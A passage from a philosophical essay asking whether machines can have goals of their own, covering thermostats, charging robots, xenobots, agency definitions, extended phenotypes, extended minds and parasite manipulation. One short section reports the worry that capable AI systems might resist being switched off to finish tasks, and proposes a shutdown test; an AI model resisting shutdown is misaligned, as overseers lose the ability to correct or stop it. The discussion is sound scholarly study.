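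A defender can reply that natural selection, which gave bacteria their ordinary goals, isn't a person and has no goals. A thermostat's maker does have goals, so we can attribute the thermostat's goal to its maker instead. This is the best way to defend the premise, but it works only while someone has that goal. Suppose that the owner of a remote house dies and the thermostat keeps the rooms at 20 degrees for another winter. Nobody now wants the house warm. We could say that the thermostat has the goal, or that there is no longer any goal and the thermostat is just following its mechanism. But the owner's death can't have changed anything inside the thermostat, so if it has no goal now, it presumably never had one, only a function, and the goal was the owner's.

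It is sensible to say that a thermostat's goal is not its own, but the reason is how little a thermostat does, not that someone built it.

Jaeger's definition makes the first premise look stronger than it is. He uses "machine" to mean a mechanism whose purpose an external agent has imposed, so it is true by definition that a machine can't have purposes that come only from itself. That leaves open whether everything people build is a machine in this sense.

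### What self-production adds

The rest of the argument depends on self-production. Jaeger argues that organisms have goals because of their organisational closure, and that algorithms lack it. In his example, the enzymes that read a cell's genes are themselves products of genes, and they fold into working shapes only in the conditions that the whole cell maintains. In a computer, the program doesn't build the processor. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run many programs.

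Most machines don't make themselves, so the second premise holds for now. The third is harder to defend, because some goals, like mating in the male antechinus, do nothing to keep the animal alive. The altered *E. coli* also gains nothing from theophylline.

Jaeger acknowledges that some organisms sacrifice themselves, but says that they mostly do so for the benefit of relatives or others of their species, and that human suicide is a rare exception. His point may explain how such behaviour evolved, but by making it he concedes that an organism's goals can conflict with its own survival.

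The premise is more plausible if self-production is a condition for having any goals at all, rather than the source of each one. The antechinus could then have the goal of mating because he is a living thing. Jaeger thinks this because a cell falls apart if it stops working, so it matters to the cell whether it finds food. An algorithm spends no energy on continuing to exist, and people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. He concludes that an algorithm can't want or need anything.

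This is a good argument about needs. A bacterium is better off when it reaches glucose, whereas a thermostat is no better off when the room is warm. But being directed at an outcome is different from having something to gain from it. Although self-production may well decide whether a system has goals for its own sake, Jaeger's argument doesn't show that a system must have something to gain from an outcome to be directed at it. The torpedo seems to be directed at an outcome from which it gains nothing.

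Someone who thinks only organisms have goals can insist that a goal must involve something to gain. This would exclude present machines, but it would make "only organisms have goals" a much narrower claim than it first appears. The claim would be compatible with a machine that senses where it is, corrects its course, plans several steps ahead and persists despite obstacles, as long as the machine gains nothing by succeeding.

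### Whether the limit is permanent

Jaeger sometimes writes as if the limit were a matter of principle. He says that even the best language model will never set its own goals, and that no system that only runs algorithms can be a true agent, even inside a robot. One reason he gives is the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's argument that any computer simulation of a living system must be incomplete. The other is that a simulated cell would still depend on hardware it didn't make.

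Jaeger accepts that computers can imitate parts of the process. John von Neumann showed that patterns in a simple grid world can produce copies of themselves, and some programs rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger objects that these things happen in a simulation, on a machine that people provide.

That objection has some force when applied to self-production, because a simulated cell doesn't make any real fat or protein. The objection has much less force when applied to goal-directed behaviour, because a program that controls a robot moves real boxes around a warehouse. The program may have no goals, but the reason can't be that its effects are only simulated.

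Elsewhere Jaeger describes the problem more like an engineer. To escape the limit, he says, an algorithm would have to build its own hardware according to its own goals. He lists three obstacles:

- Nobody knows what kind of computer architecture would give rise to intrinsic goals.
- The system would need a new form of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware.
- It would need materials that can change shape and function much more easily than today's.

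He thinks researchers are unlikely to overcome these obstacles soon, if ever. He also predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory. That prediction allows for an artificial system with goals of its own. He objects to algorithms running on the kind of computer we have now, not to everything that people make.

Biologists have made things that are partly artefact and partly organism. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the whole chromosome of a bacterium and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided. The researchers had copied most of the sequence from nature and used an existing cell, so they hadn't built life from scratch. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell. Such a cell would have a maker and would also maintain itself. If self-maintenance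 is enough to give a thing goals of its own, the cell would have them whatever its maker wanted it for, so having a maker doesn't rule them out.

López-Díaz and Gershenson treat internally grounded purpose as one of several things to look for, and say that it can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They also require that an agent adjust how it interacts with its surroundings based on possible futures, so a thermostat that responds only to the present temperature wouldn't qualify.

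### A thermostat and a robot that recharges itself

Bourrat and Barron set artefacts aside, but their relocation test is easy to apply to them. A thermostat's normal environment is presumably a house. If it is placed at random in a house, it will probably end up on a carpet or in a cupboard, unconnected to the boiler. It won't control anything or reproduce. It will stay intact for years, but only as a stone does. So the thermostat fails the test, much as a heart does.

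A robot that recharges itself has a better claim to goals of its own. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, in Bristol. They moved towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch that contained a charger. The lamp repelled a robot with a full battery, but as the battery ran down, the robot stopped avoiding the lamp and could drive in to recharge. Many robot vacuum cleaners now find their way back to a charger too.

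If such a robot lands somewhere on the floor of its usual flat, it will probably keep itself going for some time without anyone fitting it into a particular position. It will soon stop on a shelf or in the bath, it depends on mains electricity, and it can't reproduce. Some organisms have similar limits. An oak lying on its side in a wood is also in trouble, a tapeworm depends on food that its host has digested, and a mule can't reproduce.

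The robot comes close to being a candidate for having goals. The main difference is that it replaces only its charge, whereas a bacterium constantly rebuilds its own parts. When a wheel breaks or the battery wears out, a person has to fix the robot. The organisational approach therefore excludes it more clearly than the relocation test does. That test requires something to keep itself going "for some time", and a robot vacuum cleaner might do so for months.

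Bourrat and Barron could reasonably reply that their test was never meant for machines. But excluding the robot just because it is an artefact makes no use of the test. If they exclude it because it can't repair itself, they are relying on closure, and the question would arise again for a robot that could replace its own worn parts.

### Accounts with no sharp line

According to Babcock and McShea's field theory, larger structures guide machines as well as organisms. Sound from a ship's propeller spreads through the sea and gets fainter with distance, and a torpedo anywhere in this field of sound can follow it to the ship. A bacterium follows glucose in the same way.

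If they are right, we can't distinguish organisms from machines by saying that organisms are directed from inside and machines from outside. But a field alone doesn't determine where something will go. The sound that attracts a torpedo may frighten away a fish, and driftwood in the same water goes wherever the current takes it. The difference is in the things themselves, so any account of whose goal it is has to consider the thing that responds as well as the field.

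A different way to include machines is to start from what is good for a thing. Acid rain is bad for a maple tree even if nobody cares about the tree and the tree can't care about anything. Some philosophers explain this by past selection. They think selection gives a plant's parts their ends, and that whatever helps the plant achieve those ends is good for it. But people select the parts of artefacts too. A wheelbarrow has two handles because its designer wanted people to be able to lift and steer it. If a history of selection is enough to give a plant a good of its own, it seems to give one to wheelbarrows and thermostats as well.

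A supporter can accept this result and say that a wheelbarrow has a good but no feelings about it. But then the good of a bomb would be to explode. That may be no stranger than saying that it is good for a male antechinus to mate until he dies, but in both cases "good for" means something very different from "benefits". Having a good in this sense also isn't the same as having a goal, because a wheelbarrow has a good but no behaviour that could be directed at anything.

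Levin and Watson question the idea of a machine itself. They reject the choice between calling something a machine and crediting it with cognition, because a system can be entirely mechanical and still pursue goals. That choice seems hard to apply to xenobots, tiny moving objects that Levin, Josh Bongard and their colleagues made in 2020 from the skin and heart-muscle cells of frog embryos. A computer program searched for shapes that would move well, and the researchers built some of them by hand. The cells could close a wound in the xenobot and keep themselves alive for days, but the researchers had chosen movement as the aim.

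The xenobot's organisation is partly its own, and its movement serves its designers' aim. Whether it is an organism or a machine therefore has no helpful answer, but we can still ask what it maintains by itself, who chose the outcome it tends towards, and whether it corrects its course when something gets in the way. These questions are clear even when the categories are blurred, and they may have different answers for the same object.

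### A thermostat with and without its designer

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and their collaborators have tried to define agents precisely enough to find them by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

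Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it heads right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it heads left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

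Now suppose that experimenters swap the two numbers, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts heading left, it has adapted to the change, which is evidence that it was heading right because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error in training and then stop learning, because the training process adapts to changes but the finished system doesn't.

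A bacterium gets much the same result, which weakens this apparent support for the view that a machine's goals are really its makers'. If a chemical that *E. coli* swims towards became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but over many generations natural selection might favour cells that avoided it. The bacterium would then be an agent only when taken together with its evolution. So the definition doesn't separate organisms from machines, and some machines do better on it than some organisms. An engineer could build a thermostat that checks whether the room gets warmer when it switches the heater on, and reverses its rule if the room gets colder. That thermostat would adapt to the cooler without its designer's help.

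Some language models could also qualify without retraining. Kenton and colleagues say people are easy to test because we can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. We can tell a language model the same thing, and if it then acts differently for that reason, it has adapted.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* depends too much on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. The procedure finds an agent when the diagram includes separate variables for things like the mouse's decision rule, and finds none when it omits them, even though both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. The 2024 paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness, which avoids sorting everything into agents and non-agents.

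### A useless key

Measurements of goal-directedness in AI systems usually start from a goal that someone has given the system. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve such a goal. Their score is:

(actual result − result of acting at random) / (best result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

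Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and its abilities would allow 17. It manages 16, halfway between the two, so its score is 1/2. A perfect score would mean that the model did everything it could towards the goal, but it would not be evidence that the goal was the model's own, since the researchers had set it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that might reveal a goal nobody had set. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, text maps of simple mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless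 key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs.

This is limited evidence that the model had the goal of getting the key. It made few wrong moves in the maze without a door, and some of them would have gone towards the key by chance. The instructions had also explained what keys and doors were for. The model may have learned from its training text that keys in mazes are usually worth having, and be making the same sort of mistake as the insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets. To show that it had the goal, researchers would need to find that it took detours to reach the key when its way was blocked. They could also adapt the devaluation test for rats by telling the model that the key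 was worthless and seeing whether it stopped going towards the key.

Suppose that it passed those tests. The goal would then be the model's own in the sense that nobody had assigned it. It still wouldn't be grounded in self-maintenance, because the key does nothing to keep the model running. These are separate matters, and either can occur without the other:

| | Somebody assigned the goal | Nobody assigned the goal |
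|---|---|---|
| **Reaching it helps to keep the system going** | A robot returns to its charger | A bacterium swims towards glucose |
| **Reaching it doesn't help to keep the system going** | A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees | A language model collects a useless key, if it has that goal at all |

Jaeger, like Soto and Sonnenschein, treats having assigned goals and lacking self-maintenance as if they went together. Both are true of a thermostat, but not of the charging robot, and perhaps not of the language model.

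Even an AI system that tried to keep itself running might not have the kind of goal that Jaeger attributes to a cell. The cell's main goal is to stay alive, and finding food serves that goal. Kenton and colleagues mention the worry that capable AI systems could pursue self-preservation as a means to some other goal, since a system can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. An observer who saw only that a system resisted being switched off couldn't tell whether staying on was its main goal or a means to another. One test would be to give the system a task that it could complete only by shutting itself down, and see whether it did so.

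## Whether machines belong to the human phenotype

Asking whether a goal belongs to a machine or to its maker assumes that the two are separate. Defenders of the organism-only view can deny this. When someone picks up a cup, we don't ask whether the hand has its own goal, because the hand is part of the person. If a thermostat is part of the human phenotype in much the same way, asking whether it has its own goals may be just as misplaced. This defence works only if machines are part of the human phenotype.

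### Limbs outside the body

The English writer Samuel Butler had a version of this idea decades before biologists had the word "phenotype". In an 1865 article in a New Zealand newspaper, he described machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A writer in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) compares the shaft of a spade to an extra bone in the digger's arm and the iron plate to a new kind of hand. The same writer calls a railway train a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

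Butler also imagined the opposite in an 1863 article, which described machines as a new form of life that people were breeding and that would one day treat people as people treat horses and dogs. Another writer in *Erewhon* argues for this view, and convinces his country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help by pointing out that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to reproduce.

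Butler could describe the same machines as limbs and as living things because he compared what they do. That comparison doesn't show what a machine is part of. A horse carries people further than their legs could, but nobody thinks it is one of the rider's limbs. We need another way to decide what belongs to an organism, and the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed one in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982).

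### A caddis larva's case and a beaver's dam

Dawkins argued that the skin is an arbitrary place for a phenotype to stop, because genes also have effects beyond it. Something outside the body counts as an extended phenotype if it meets three conditions:

- The organisms that produce it differ in their genes.
- Those genetic differences cause differences in the thing outside the body.
- The differences in that thing affect how many copies of the genes reach later generations.

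The conditions are about differences because no gene builds anything on its own. A gene "for" dark stones is just a version whose carriers, in the same surroundings, use darker stones than carriers of another version.

One of Dawkins's main examples was the caddis fly, which lives in water as a larva. Many species build a tube of small stones, glue it together with silk and carry it around for protection. Suppose that one gene comes in two versions and affects the colour of the stones:

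1. One version makes the larva's cells produce a slightly different protein.
2. The protein changes how part of the larva's nervous system develops.
3. As a result, the larva picks up dark stones more often than light ones.
4. Its case is therefore darker than other cases.
5. On a dark stream bed, fish overlook dark cases, so more of these larvae survive and breed.
6. Their offspring inherit the same version of the gene, which becomes more common.

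If half the larvae carry this version, and 60% of them survive compared with 50% of the others, its share rises from 50% to about 55% in one generation. (This ignores the fact that each larva has two copies of the gene.)

Biologists already count the larva's choice of stones as part of its phenotype, although the gene affects that choice only through proteins and nerves. Dawkins argues that the colour of the case is one more step along the same causal chain.

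The caddis gene is hypothetical, but researchers have found real genetic effects on burrows. In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra reported on crosses between oldfield mice, which dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, and deer mice, which dig a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Among the hybrids' offspring, three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and another affected whether there was an escape tunnel. The crosses don't show whether longer burrows help mice leave more offspring, so they are better evidence for the earlier steps than for the last two.

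A beaver's dam involves a similar chain. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that young beavers could build dams without having seen others do it, and that the sound of running water encouraged them to build. Suppose one version of a gene makes beavers respond more strongly to that sound. Its carriers plug more leaks, so their ponds stay deeper. Deep water makes it harder for wolves to reach the lodge and lets the beavers swim to their food store under the ice in winter. If more of the carriers' young survive, this version of the gene spreads.

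Dawkins accepts that no single beaver's genes explain a dam, because a family builds it together. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, he imagines a research centre, opening in 2032, where geneticists study how genes in several animals affect one artefact, just as they now study how several genes in one animal affect its height. On his account, a dam is a phenotype of genes, whichever bodies those genes are in, and a host's behaviour can be a phenotype of its parasite's genes. Calling a dam "an extension of the beaver" is therefore less precise than his account.

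### Where the thermostat fails

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms up, while newer ones usually have an electronic sensor. This difference is explained by what engineers have learned, what components cost and what customers want, not by genetic differences between the engineers. The same engineer could design both kinds, and a company can switch from one to the other without replacing any staff.

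The thermostat therefore fails Dawkins's second condition, and so it also fails the third. Suppose a new design makes an engineer rich, and she has more children as a result. Her genes become more common, but she has no version of a gene that favours this design over others, so no such version can spread.

Thermostats are an extended phenotype in Dawkins's sense only if there are genetic differences between people that selection could act on because of their effects on thermostats. Comparing people with chimpanzees shows only that human genes make thermostats possible. Chimpanzees don't make thermostats, and genetic differences between the two species are surely part of the reason, but the same is true of writing limericks and filling in tax returns.

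A thermostat's *setting* has a slightly better chance of counting as part of the human phenotype. Roughly a fifth of people lack a muscle protein called alpha-actinin-3 because of the versions of a gene they inherited. In 2021 Victoria Wyckelsma and her colleagues had men sit in water at 14°C, and those without the protein were better at keeping warm. If such people also prefer cooler rooms, which the experiment didn't test, a genetic difference would cause a difference in how people set the dial. That difference would also have to affect how many children they have. Even then, only the setting would qualify, not the thermostat's design.

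Dawkins considered a very similar case in 2004, in a reply to three critics, Kevin Laland, Scott Turner and Eva Jablonka. People often asked him whether a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype, as a dam is part of a beaver's. He said it is not, because extended phenotypes must be "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them" (alleles are alternative versions of a gene). Natural selection doesn't favour or eliminate an architect's alleles because of how the architect designs a building.

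Baumard, André and colleagues (2023), in *The gene's-eye view of culture*, summarise Dawkins's reason as the lack of genes "for" designing buildings. That is close, but makes his position sound easier to refute than it is. Genes may well affect how good someone is at imagining shapes, and so whether they become an architect. His position is compatible with this, because it depends on whether genetic differences lead to differences between buildings that then help or harm those same genes.

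He allowed that his answer might be less firm if we counted other things that are copied, such as memes, ideas or habits that spread from person to person. The design of a thermostat could then be a phenotype of engineering ideas that compete for engineers' attention. This wouldn't help the organism-only view much, because the thermostat would be an extension of the ideas and not of any human being.

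For Dawkins, the question is how the differences between tools arise, whatever species makes them. His imaginary institute studies tool use by chimpanzees, sea otters and woodpecker finches as memes. He may have been wrong about the finches, which use twigs or cactus spines to get insects out of bark. Sabine Tebbich and her colleagues reported in 2001 that young finches learned to do this whether or not they could watch an adult.

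### Counting whatever evolved minds produce

Baumard and colleagues think Dawkins's condition is too narrow for animals with flexible minds. Their argument is roughly:

1. In such animals, natural selection mostly favours genes for general preferences, such as wanting food or status, and for general abilities, such as memory and planning. It doesn't favour genes for each particular thing the animals do.
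2. People use these abilities to invent things that satisfy their preferences.
3. The genes behind the preferences and abilities spread because inventions like these helped earlier people to survive and reproduce.
4. So the things people invent are extended phenotypes of those genes, even when the inventions are new.

Baumard and colleagues use writing as an example. Nobody has genes that evolved for writing, and the human visual system is much older than any alphabet. But people wanted to communicate and remember things, and they were able to see that marks on a surface could help. Baumard and colleagues conclude that writing is an extended phenotype of the genes behind those desires and abilities. They say the same about make-up, religious rituals and political constitutions. On this account, thermostats are extended phenotypes too, since people like to be warm and can work out how to control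 the temperature.

Their best evidence comes from other animals. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures to attract females, and now decorate them with plastic chips, coins and rifle shells. Apes sometimes make nests from shredded newspaper. These materials are far too recent for the animals to have evolved to use them, but it would be odd to say that a bower stops being an extended phenotype when the bird adds a piece of plastic.

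That seems right, but Dawkins's conditions already allow for it. The French artist Hubert Duprat has given caddis larvae gold flakes and pearls, which they use to build their cases. If larvae differ genetically in the size of the pieces they choose, those differences will show up in gold as well as in gravel. A bird's inherited liking for blue could likewise lead it to collect both blue feathers and blue plastic, and females could choose between males based on their collections. So something made from new materials can still be an extended phenotype in Dawkins's sense. The thermostat doesn't meet his conditions because its design doesn't vary with anyone's genes, and the bowerbird example doesn't change that.

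Baumard and colleagues consider two other ways in which human inventions seem unlike dams. The first is that people improve on what earlier generations made, but other animals also reuse old structures. Termites move into abandoned mounds, and some hermit crabs live in shells that earlier crabs have remodelled. The second is that many human products have thousands of unrelated makers who want different things. Notre-Dame in Paris, for example, came from a bargain between the clergy, the king, the craftsmen's guilds and the people who paid for it. Baumard and colleagues call the cathedral a joint phenotype, like a nest built by a male and a female whose interests partly conflict.

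This plausibly describes how people build cathedrals and complicated machines. But it makes the claim that "the machine carries out human goals" less informative, because the people involved may have different goals and none of them may want exactly what they end up building. A compromise between a hundred engineers, their managers and their customers isn't obviously the goal of any one organism.

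More generally, widening the concept makes it explain less. Under Dawkins's conditions, an extended phenotype has the form it does because genes that produced other forms left fewer copies. On the wider account, calling something an extended phenotype means only that people made it with minds that evolution had shaped. A contraceptive pill qualifies because people want sex without pregnancy, though it works by stopping their genes from being passed on. Our genes also don't explain why thermostats changed from metal strips to electronic sensors.

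Baumard and colleagues would probably accept much of this. In another version of their chapter, they say that describing genes as agents that "build" cultural products is a metaphor. They also give people's own goals a central role, with evolution supplying general goals and individuals finding ways to reach them. So we can explain the thermostat by saying that people wanted to be warm and worked out how to heat a room automatically. If we add that the thermostat belongs to the human phenotype, we are reminded where the desire for warmth came from, but we learn nothing more about the thermostat.

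*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines an extended phenotype even more loosely, as any change an organism makes to its environment, intentionally or not, that might influence its reproductive success. A thermostat would count if a warm house could help someone's children survive the winter. But so would a river that a factory owner has poisoned, if the water might make him infertile. It would be strange to call the river part of him in anything like the way his hand is.

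### An outside organ or part of the surroundings

Scott Turner, a physiologist and one of the critics Dawkins answered in 2004, starts from how organisms work instead of from genes. In *The Extended Organism* (2000), he argued that the structures animals build can be organs outside their bodies. A lung controls the exchange of gases between an animal's blood and the air. The tall mounds that some African termites build do similar work for the colony, which lives mostly in a nest below. The mound helps stale air leave and fresh air enter, and the termites repair any damage to it.

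For Turner, something belongs to an extended organism because it helps manage the flow of matter and energy between the organism and its surroundings. We can test whether a termite mound does this by measuring the air inside it, without knowing anything about the termites' genes.

A living-room thermostat does well by this standard. People keep warm by shivering, narrowing the blood vessels in their skin and putting on jumpers, and a heating system does some of this work for them. Turner's approach also gives a stronger case than Dawkins's for including Butler's spade in the human phenotype, because a spade changes what a digger can do with the energy from his muscles.

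But the same thermostat could control the temperature of a room full of computers in an empty building. It would have the same parts and behave the same way without regulating anyone's body. A torpedo or a chess program doesn't regulate anyone's body either. If we relax the standard to include those machines, perhaps by counting indirect help to people, it becomes hard to find a useful object that doesn't qualify. Turner's idea is more helpful for a pacemaker or a heated house than for machines in general.

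Other biologists treat artefacts as part of the builder's environment. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) use "niche construction" for the ways organisms modify the environments that then select among them. According to Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, niche construction theory places an animal's artefacts in its environment, where they can put selective pressure on the builder and its descendants, while Dawkins's extended phenotype groups them with the builder's genes.

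The dam shows why the difference might matter. *What's new about niche construction theory?* objects that Dawkins's account captures only part of what a dam does. A dam affects the spread of genes for building dams, but it also creates a lake, where beavers face different conditions than they would by a stream. Genes that help them swim or store food under water may become more useful, even if those genes have nothing to do with building. Dairy farming is a standard human example. Where people kept animals for milk, selection favoured genes that let adults digest it.

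How much this feedback matters has to be settled case by case. Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021), in *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, tested whether spiders that build structures such as webs have evolved new body shapes at a different rate from spiders that don't. Building explained little of the variation, and they concluded that selection acting directly on the body mattered more. This is evidence against assuming that whatever an animal builds must have changed how its body evolved. But the study covers only one group of animals and one kind of effect, so it doesn't show that beavers' ponds or human farms are unimportant.

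Sometimes both descriptions apply. A dam can be an extended phenotype of the genes that affect how beavers build, and also part of the environment that selects among their other genes. For thermostats, though, only the second description has much support. Over many generations, central heating might weaken selection for coping well with cold. Thermostats would then be a cause of changes in the human phenotype, as the climate can be, without being part of it.

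### The sense the argument needs

The accounts give different answers about an ordinary thermostat:

| Account | What connects an artefact to its builder or user | Does a thermostat belong to us? |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins's extended phenotype | Genetic differences between builders cause differences in the artefact, and these affect how well the genes spread | No |
| Baumard and colleagues' wider version | Evolved minds produce the artefact to satisfy evolved preferences | Yes, along with most other things people make on purpose |
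| Turner's extended organism | The artefact helps to manage the organism's exchanges with its surroundings | Yes in a living room, but probably not in a computer room |
| Niche construction | The builder changes the environment that selects among its genes | No, it is part of our environment |

The organism-only view is about machines in general, so its defenders need a sense of "phenotype" that covers torpedoes and AI systems as well as heating. Only Baumard and colleagues' version in the table does. But defenders who use it can't also rely on the comparison with a beaver's dam, because the dam is part of the beaver's phenotype in Dawkins's sense, which has a condition that machines don't meet.

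The comparison with a hand also gives them little support. A hand grows as part of the body, which feeds and repairs it, whereas a thermostat belongs to the human phenotype, in Baumard and colleagues' sense, because people invented it to get something they wanted. This is a claim about the machine's origin, and it is very close to the premise that a machine's purpose comes from its maker or user. Someone who thinks that a machine's origin doesn't settle whose goal it pursues won't be persuaded by calling the machine part of an extended phenotype. Baumard and colleagues note that some researchers treat pets as extended phenotypes, yet a pet dog's goals are surely its own.

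A defender of the view could drop the word "phenotype" and say that machines are human tools. That would be clearer and would avoid an unnecessary dispute about genes, but biology would no longer give the view any special support on this point.

### Extended phenotypes and extended minds

If a device were literally part of someone's mind, a goal stored in it could be that person's goal, just as a goal stored in their brain is. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that minds can include things outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes there. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed that the museum was at that address before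 he looked it up.

The fact that phenotypes can extend beyond the skin does not show that minds can, even though a mind is part of an animal's phenotype. A beaver's phenotype includes both its teeth and its dam, but its teeth don't extend into the dam.

The philosopher Armin Schulz criticised this use of biology in *Overextension* (2013). He argued that the extended phenotype can neither support nor clarify the extended mind, because the two ideas differ too much in structure and motive. Dawkins wanted to explain how natural selection acts on genes through their effects, whereas Clark and Chalmers wanted to know what makes up a person's thoughts and beliefs, a question that doesn't depend on whether people evolved.

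Showing that a machine belongs to the human phenotype wouldn't show that it belongs to anyone's mind, and a machine could belong to someone's mind without being an extended phenotype. A caddis larva's case, which protects the larva from fish, can be an extended phenotype although it stores no memories. Otto's notebook might be part of his memory although the differences between his notebook and other people's don't correspond to differences in their genes.

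Some defenders of extended minds don't rely on Dawkins. *What is the extension of the extended mind?* notes that Robert Wilson and Andy Clark side with niche construction and with developmental systems theory, which treats genes as only one of many things an organism needs to develop. Schulz thinks developmental systems theory doesn't help their case either, because something can help to produce a mind without being part of it. A child may need a teacher to learn arithmetic, but the teacher isn't part of her thinking when she later adds up a bill on her own.

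Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an ordinary thermostat is probably not part of its owner's. Otto consults his notebook when he decides what to do, and he trusts what he finds there. A thermostat's owner may set the dial in October and not think about it again until spring. If she comes to prefer 18 degrees but forgets to change the setting from 20, the thermostat will keep heating the house to 20.

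## Whether an extended phenotype can have goals of its own

Suppose that machines are extended phenotypes after all, in whatever sense a defender of the organism-only view prefers. It still doesn't follow that they have no goals of their own. The argument needs a second premise:

1. Machines are part of the human phenotype.
2. Nothing that is part of another organism's phenotype has goals of its own.
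3. So machines have no goals of their own.

Premise 2 is easy to leave out because it seems obvious in the case of the beaver's dam. But a pile of sticks and mud would have no goals whoever built it, so a fair test needs something that is both an extended phenotype and a plausible agent. Dawkins wrote a great deal about such cases. He proposed that a parasite's genes can affect what its host does, and that the host's behaviour is then part of the parasite's phenotype. Spurrett points out in *The Extended Cuckoo* that *The Extended Phenotype* mentions parasites on more than ten times as many pages as spiders' webs.

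### Caterpillars that die in the treetops

Healthy caterpillars of the spongy moth, which older papers call the gypsy moth, climb trees at night to feed. They spend the day in the soil or in cracks in the bark, where birds can't see them, according to Penn State. Caterpillars infected with a certain baculovirus stay up in the tree and die there. Their bodies then turn to liquid and release virus particles, which infect caterpillars below.

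The entomologist Kelli Hoover described the likely mechanism to Science Friday (2011):

1. A viral gene called *egt* inactivates the hormone that makes the caterpillar moult.
2. A caterpillar normally stops feeding for a long time when it moults. Without the hormone, it keeps feeding.
3. It therefore stays among the leaves during the day. Hoover said that a caterpillar out on the leaves in daylight almost always has the virus.

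In *A gene for an extended phenotype*, Hoover and her colleagues tested the role of the viral gene *egt*. They put infected caterpillars in tall plastic bottles with food at the bottom and a screen to climb. Caterpillars with the normal virus died high up. Those with a virus that lacked *egt* behaved much the same at first, but late in the infection they went back to the bottom and died there. When the researchers restored the gene, caterpillars died high up again.

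So a genetic difference between viruses caused a difference in what caterpillars did, as Dawkins's conditions require. An experiment in bottles can't show that dying high up helps the virus spread in a forest, though it is easy to see how it would.

The *egt* gene may work differently in other species. In *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) studied beet armyworm caterpillars infected with a related virus. Deleting *egt* again prevented the climb, but these caterpillars died after about 65 hours instead of 74, before those infected with the intact virus had begun to climb, so the gene may help just by keeping the host alive long enough. Han and colleagues also note that *egt* plays no role in the climbing caused by another baculovirus. In *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues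 (2025) trace climbing to a host hormone that controls the use of fat.

Whatever the mechanism, the virus has no eyes or legs and relies on the caterpillar's. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which infected armyworms moved toward light, dying near the top of a jar when it was lit from above and at the bottom when it was lit from below. An infected caterpillar is still an organism that senses its surroundings and moves accordingly, so defenders of the organism-only view should allow that it can have goals.

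### The behaviour and the host

A defender can reply that only the caterpillar's altered behaviour belongs to the virus's phenotype. The caterpillar is an organism with goals, but the virus didn't make it and has changed only one thing about it, so the caterpillar isn't a phenotype with goals.

This is a correct reading of Dawkins, whose conditions concern differences that genes make. But we should be equally careful about machines. If some feature of a machine is a human phenotype, it doesn't follow that the machine has no goals, just as it doesn't follow for the caterpillar.

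The caterpillar's daytime feeding is also a problem for the view that behaviour serves the goals of whichever organism's phenotype it belongs to. On that view, the feeding would serve a goal of the virus, but a virus probably has no goals, and many biologists don't count viruses as organisms.

Some manipulation depends on the host having something like a goal. Spurrett quotes Dawkins's description of a reed warbler as "an active, complex machine, with sense organs, muscles and a brain". A cuckoo chick can influence the warbler only through the warbler's senses. When researchers played recordings of a cuckoo chick begging, reed warblers brought more food, whatever was in the nest. The calls wouldn't work on a bird that made no effort to feed its young.

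The defender's best remaining point is that people make the whole machine, whereas parasites use hosts that already exist. Dog breeds partly answer this, because spaniels have goals of their own, such as getting food, even though they would not exist without generations of breeders. But the breeders began with animals that already had goals.

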